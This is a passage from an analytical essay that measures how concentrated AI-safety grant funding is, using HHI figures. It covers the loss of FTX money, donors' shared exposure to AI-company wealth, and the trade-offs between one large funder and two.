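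Calculating a rough index for 2022 requires figures for the other funders. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had 47 grants under its AI heading that year, worth $72.3 million. SFF gave about $18 million across all its causes, not only AI safety, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5–6 million a year in that period, and the table uses the lower figure.

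| Funder | 2022 ($m) | Share with FTX | Share without FTX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 72.3 | 56.8% | 75.9% |
| FTX Future Fund | 32 | 25.1% | – |
| SFF | 18 | 14.1% | 18.9% |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 5 | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| **HHI** | | **0.407** | **0.614** |
| **Effective number** | | **2.46** | **1.63** |

In the summer of 2022, the HHI made the field's funding look much safer than it was, because the arrival of the FTX Future Fund had lowered the index by a third. Within months, a quarter of the listed money had no source. Although the amounts are uncertain, FTX clearly lowered the HHI. If only half of SFF's money went to AI safety, for example, the HHI is 0.454 with FTX and 0.716 without.

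The HHI would have looked reassuring even if the fund had grown much larger. About a fifth of the $160 million went to AI safety. At the same proportion, $1 billion would have meant $200 million for the field, and 68% of the field's money would have come from FTX, a company about to fail. The HHI would have been 0.523, still lower than without FTX.

Many grantees who had received FTX donations after 11 August 2022 also had to return them in the bankruptcy proceedings. The portfolio formula leaves out this risk because it treats past grants as safe.

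Other funders replaced only part of the loss. SFF's giving rose from about $18 million to $33 million in 2023, including $30 million for AI safety, but Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants fell to about $46 million. That fall may be partly due to timing, since Open Philanthropy often makes large multi-year awards. With $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, the 2023 total was $80.3 million, 37% less than in 2022. The HHI for 2023 is 0.471, lower than the 2022 figure without FTX, partly because the largest funder gave less, which doesn't help grantees.

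The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023) grant report explains that the fund raised its standard for applicants at the end of 2022 as overall funding fell. Under the new standard, it would not have made 28% of its earlier 2022 grants. The fund itself depended on the largest donor, Open Philanthropy, for about 45% of its 2022 funding.

It is harder to tell whether the wider funding gap closed later. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) calculated that grants for reducing long-term risks, including those from AI, were 13% lower in 2024 than in 2022. The post's writer had described a decline in giving across causes, but withdrew that claim after adding missing grants to the data.

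### Shared fortunes among today's donors

Some of the money in different rows of the funder table comes from the same person, so it has a correlation of 1. Moskovitz's money, for example, is in the rows for Coefficient Giving, SFF and Lightcone Commons. The terms of gifts can also link donors. Manifund records that Tallinn's $10 million for the first Lightcone Commons round was conditional on another $10 million from other funders. If enough of them had withdrawn, the round could have lost Tallinn's money too, even with his fortune unchanged. BlueDot Impact's grants similarly depend in part on another funder in the table. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving transferred its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot, along with a grant to support it.

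The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on the value of OpenAI, while Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, but by default they donate the shares they receive to the Against Malaria Foundation, so their future grants don't depend on how those investments perform. The policy doesn't cover a donor's private holdings. Chen suspects that Moskovitz's and Tallinn's fortunes both depend on AI companies, and if so, that would matter much more than the investments the policy covers.

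This kind of exposure may grow, because the people best placed to become large new donors own shares in AI companies. Suppose four of them join the 2026 field and each give $250 million, as much as the OpenAI Foundation. The HHI falls from 0.330 to 0.170. If all donors' giving varies independently, the proportional variability of total funding falls from 0.57σ to 0.41σ. But if giving by the four newcomers and the OpenAI Foundation always rises and falls together, because AI share prices do, the variability stays at 0.57σ even though the field has $1 billion more.

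### Who could replace a lost funder

Replacing Coefficient Giving would take staff as well as money. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of 75 full-time employees working on AI safety, and that the other twelve funders have 65 in total. Coefficient Giving therefore has 54% of the staff, the same as its share of expected 2026 money. If the others raised enough to cover its grants, each of their employees would have to handle about $28 million a year instead of $13 million. The staff shortage could be smaller than this, because the counts leave out the part-time evaluators at SFF and Lightcone Commons, and because people who lost their jobs at Coefficient Giving could go to work for its successors.

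*Overall Open Philanthropy funding*, an analysis written after FTX collapsed, described it as uncertain whether Open Philanthropy had the capacity to evaluate the extra grants. In September 2023 Ajeya Cotra, who worked there, said that all of its AI teams were quite understaffed, and Cotra was its only grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety. Money from a surviving donor may therefore arrive too late for a group with only a few months of reserves.

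### One large funder or two

Lewars, the donor adviser who compared Coefficient Giving to a monopsony, thinks the world would be better off in 2027 with two Coefficient Givings of the present size than with one twice as large. The reasons include the financial risk to grantees, the blind spots of any single organisation, and the difficulty of judging both $100 million and $100,000 grants well within one organisation.

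The indices can help with the financial part. Take the expected 2026 figures and add $1 billion, either to Coefficient Giving or to an independent twin:

| | One funder giving $2bn | Two giving $1bn each |
|---|---|---|
| HHI | 0.508 | 0.262 |
| Variability if all donors are independent | 0.71σ | 0.51σ |
| Field's money lost if one of them leaves | 70% | 35% |
| Chance of losing $2bn, if each has a 10% chance of leaving | 10% | 1% |
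| Chance of losing at least $1bn | 10% | 19% |
| Average loss from these departures | $200m | $200m |

With two funders instead of one, a catastrophic loss is much rarer and a serious loss is almost twice as common, but the average loss is the same. Lewars's case is strong if the field could survive losing a third of its money but not two thirds. That seems likely, because the remaining funders could rescue the best projects after the smaller loss. The advantage disappears if both organisations depend on the same fortune.

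The grantees that try to keep any one source to a minority of their budget include many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees, according to Coefficient Giving itself. They can't all have succeeded. If no organisation had received more than half of its grant money from Coefficient Giving in 2025, Coefficient Giving's share of the field could not have exceeded 50%, and it was 72.2%. Let f be the fraction of the field's money that went to organisations above the halfway mark. Even if they got everything from Coefficient Giving and all the others got exactly half, then

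f + (1 − f)/2 ≥ 0.722

so f was at least 44%. For expected 2026 the minimum is only 8%, so the target is becoming much easier to meet. (Income from governments or fees could bring Coefficient Giving below half of an organisation's total budget sooner.)

Coefficient Giving points out that such a limit can turn $1 from another donor into about $1 more from Good Ventures, which is attractive to new donors, but the same rule also magnifies the loss when a donor leaves. Suppose a group gets $2 million from Good Ventures and $2 million from others, and a donor who gives $1 million leaves. If the group keeps Good Ventures to half of its budget, it must also give up $1 million from Good Ventures, and its budget falls from $4 million to $2 million. In practice, the group would probably relax the rule.

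Lewars also gives arguments against having two funders. New foundations may poach staff from existing ones, and inexperienced grantmakers will probably choose worse projects at first. Two funders can also pay for the same work by accident. Of these objections, Lewars takes the "unilateralist's curse" most seriously: when several funders can act alone, a harmful project can get funded even if only the most optimistic of them thinks it is worthwhile.

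Some invented error rates show the trade-off. If each funder independently has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one approves it is 5% with one funder, about 10% with two and 54% with fifteen. Lewars replies that there will probably be fewer than fifteen funders of this size and that they can share information before deciding. Given the 54%, the first point is weak, so the reply depends heavily on whether funders share information. But independent judgement also protects good projects. If each funder wrongly rejects a good project 30% of the time, two independent funders both reject it only 9% of the time.

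No concentration index accounts for these error rates. The HHI would be the same whether both funders had excellent judgement or both were careless, and it doesn't measure whether harmful grants or missed opportunities do more damage.

The indices also don't measure influence. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea, and believes that smaller organisations usually follow its assessments. If so, Coefficient Giving affects decisions about money that the table lists under other funders. Separate funders can also rely on the same people, so an applicant turned down by one may find the same person advising the next. The head of the Transformative AI Fund is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, and the founder of AISTOF sits on an advisory board for Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme.
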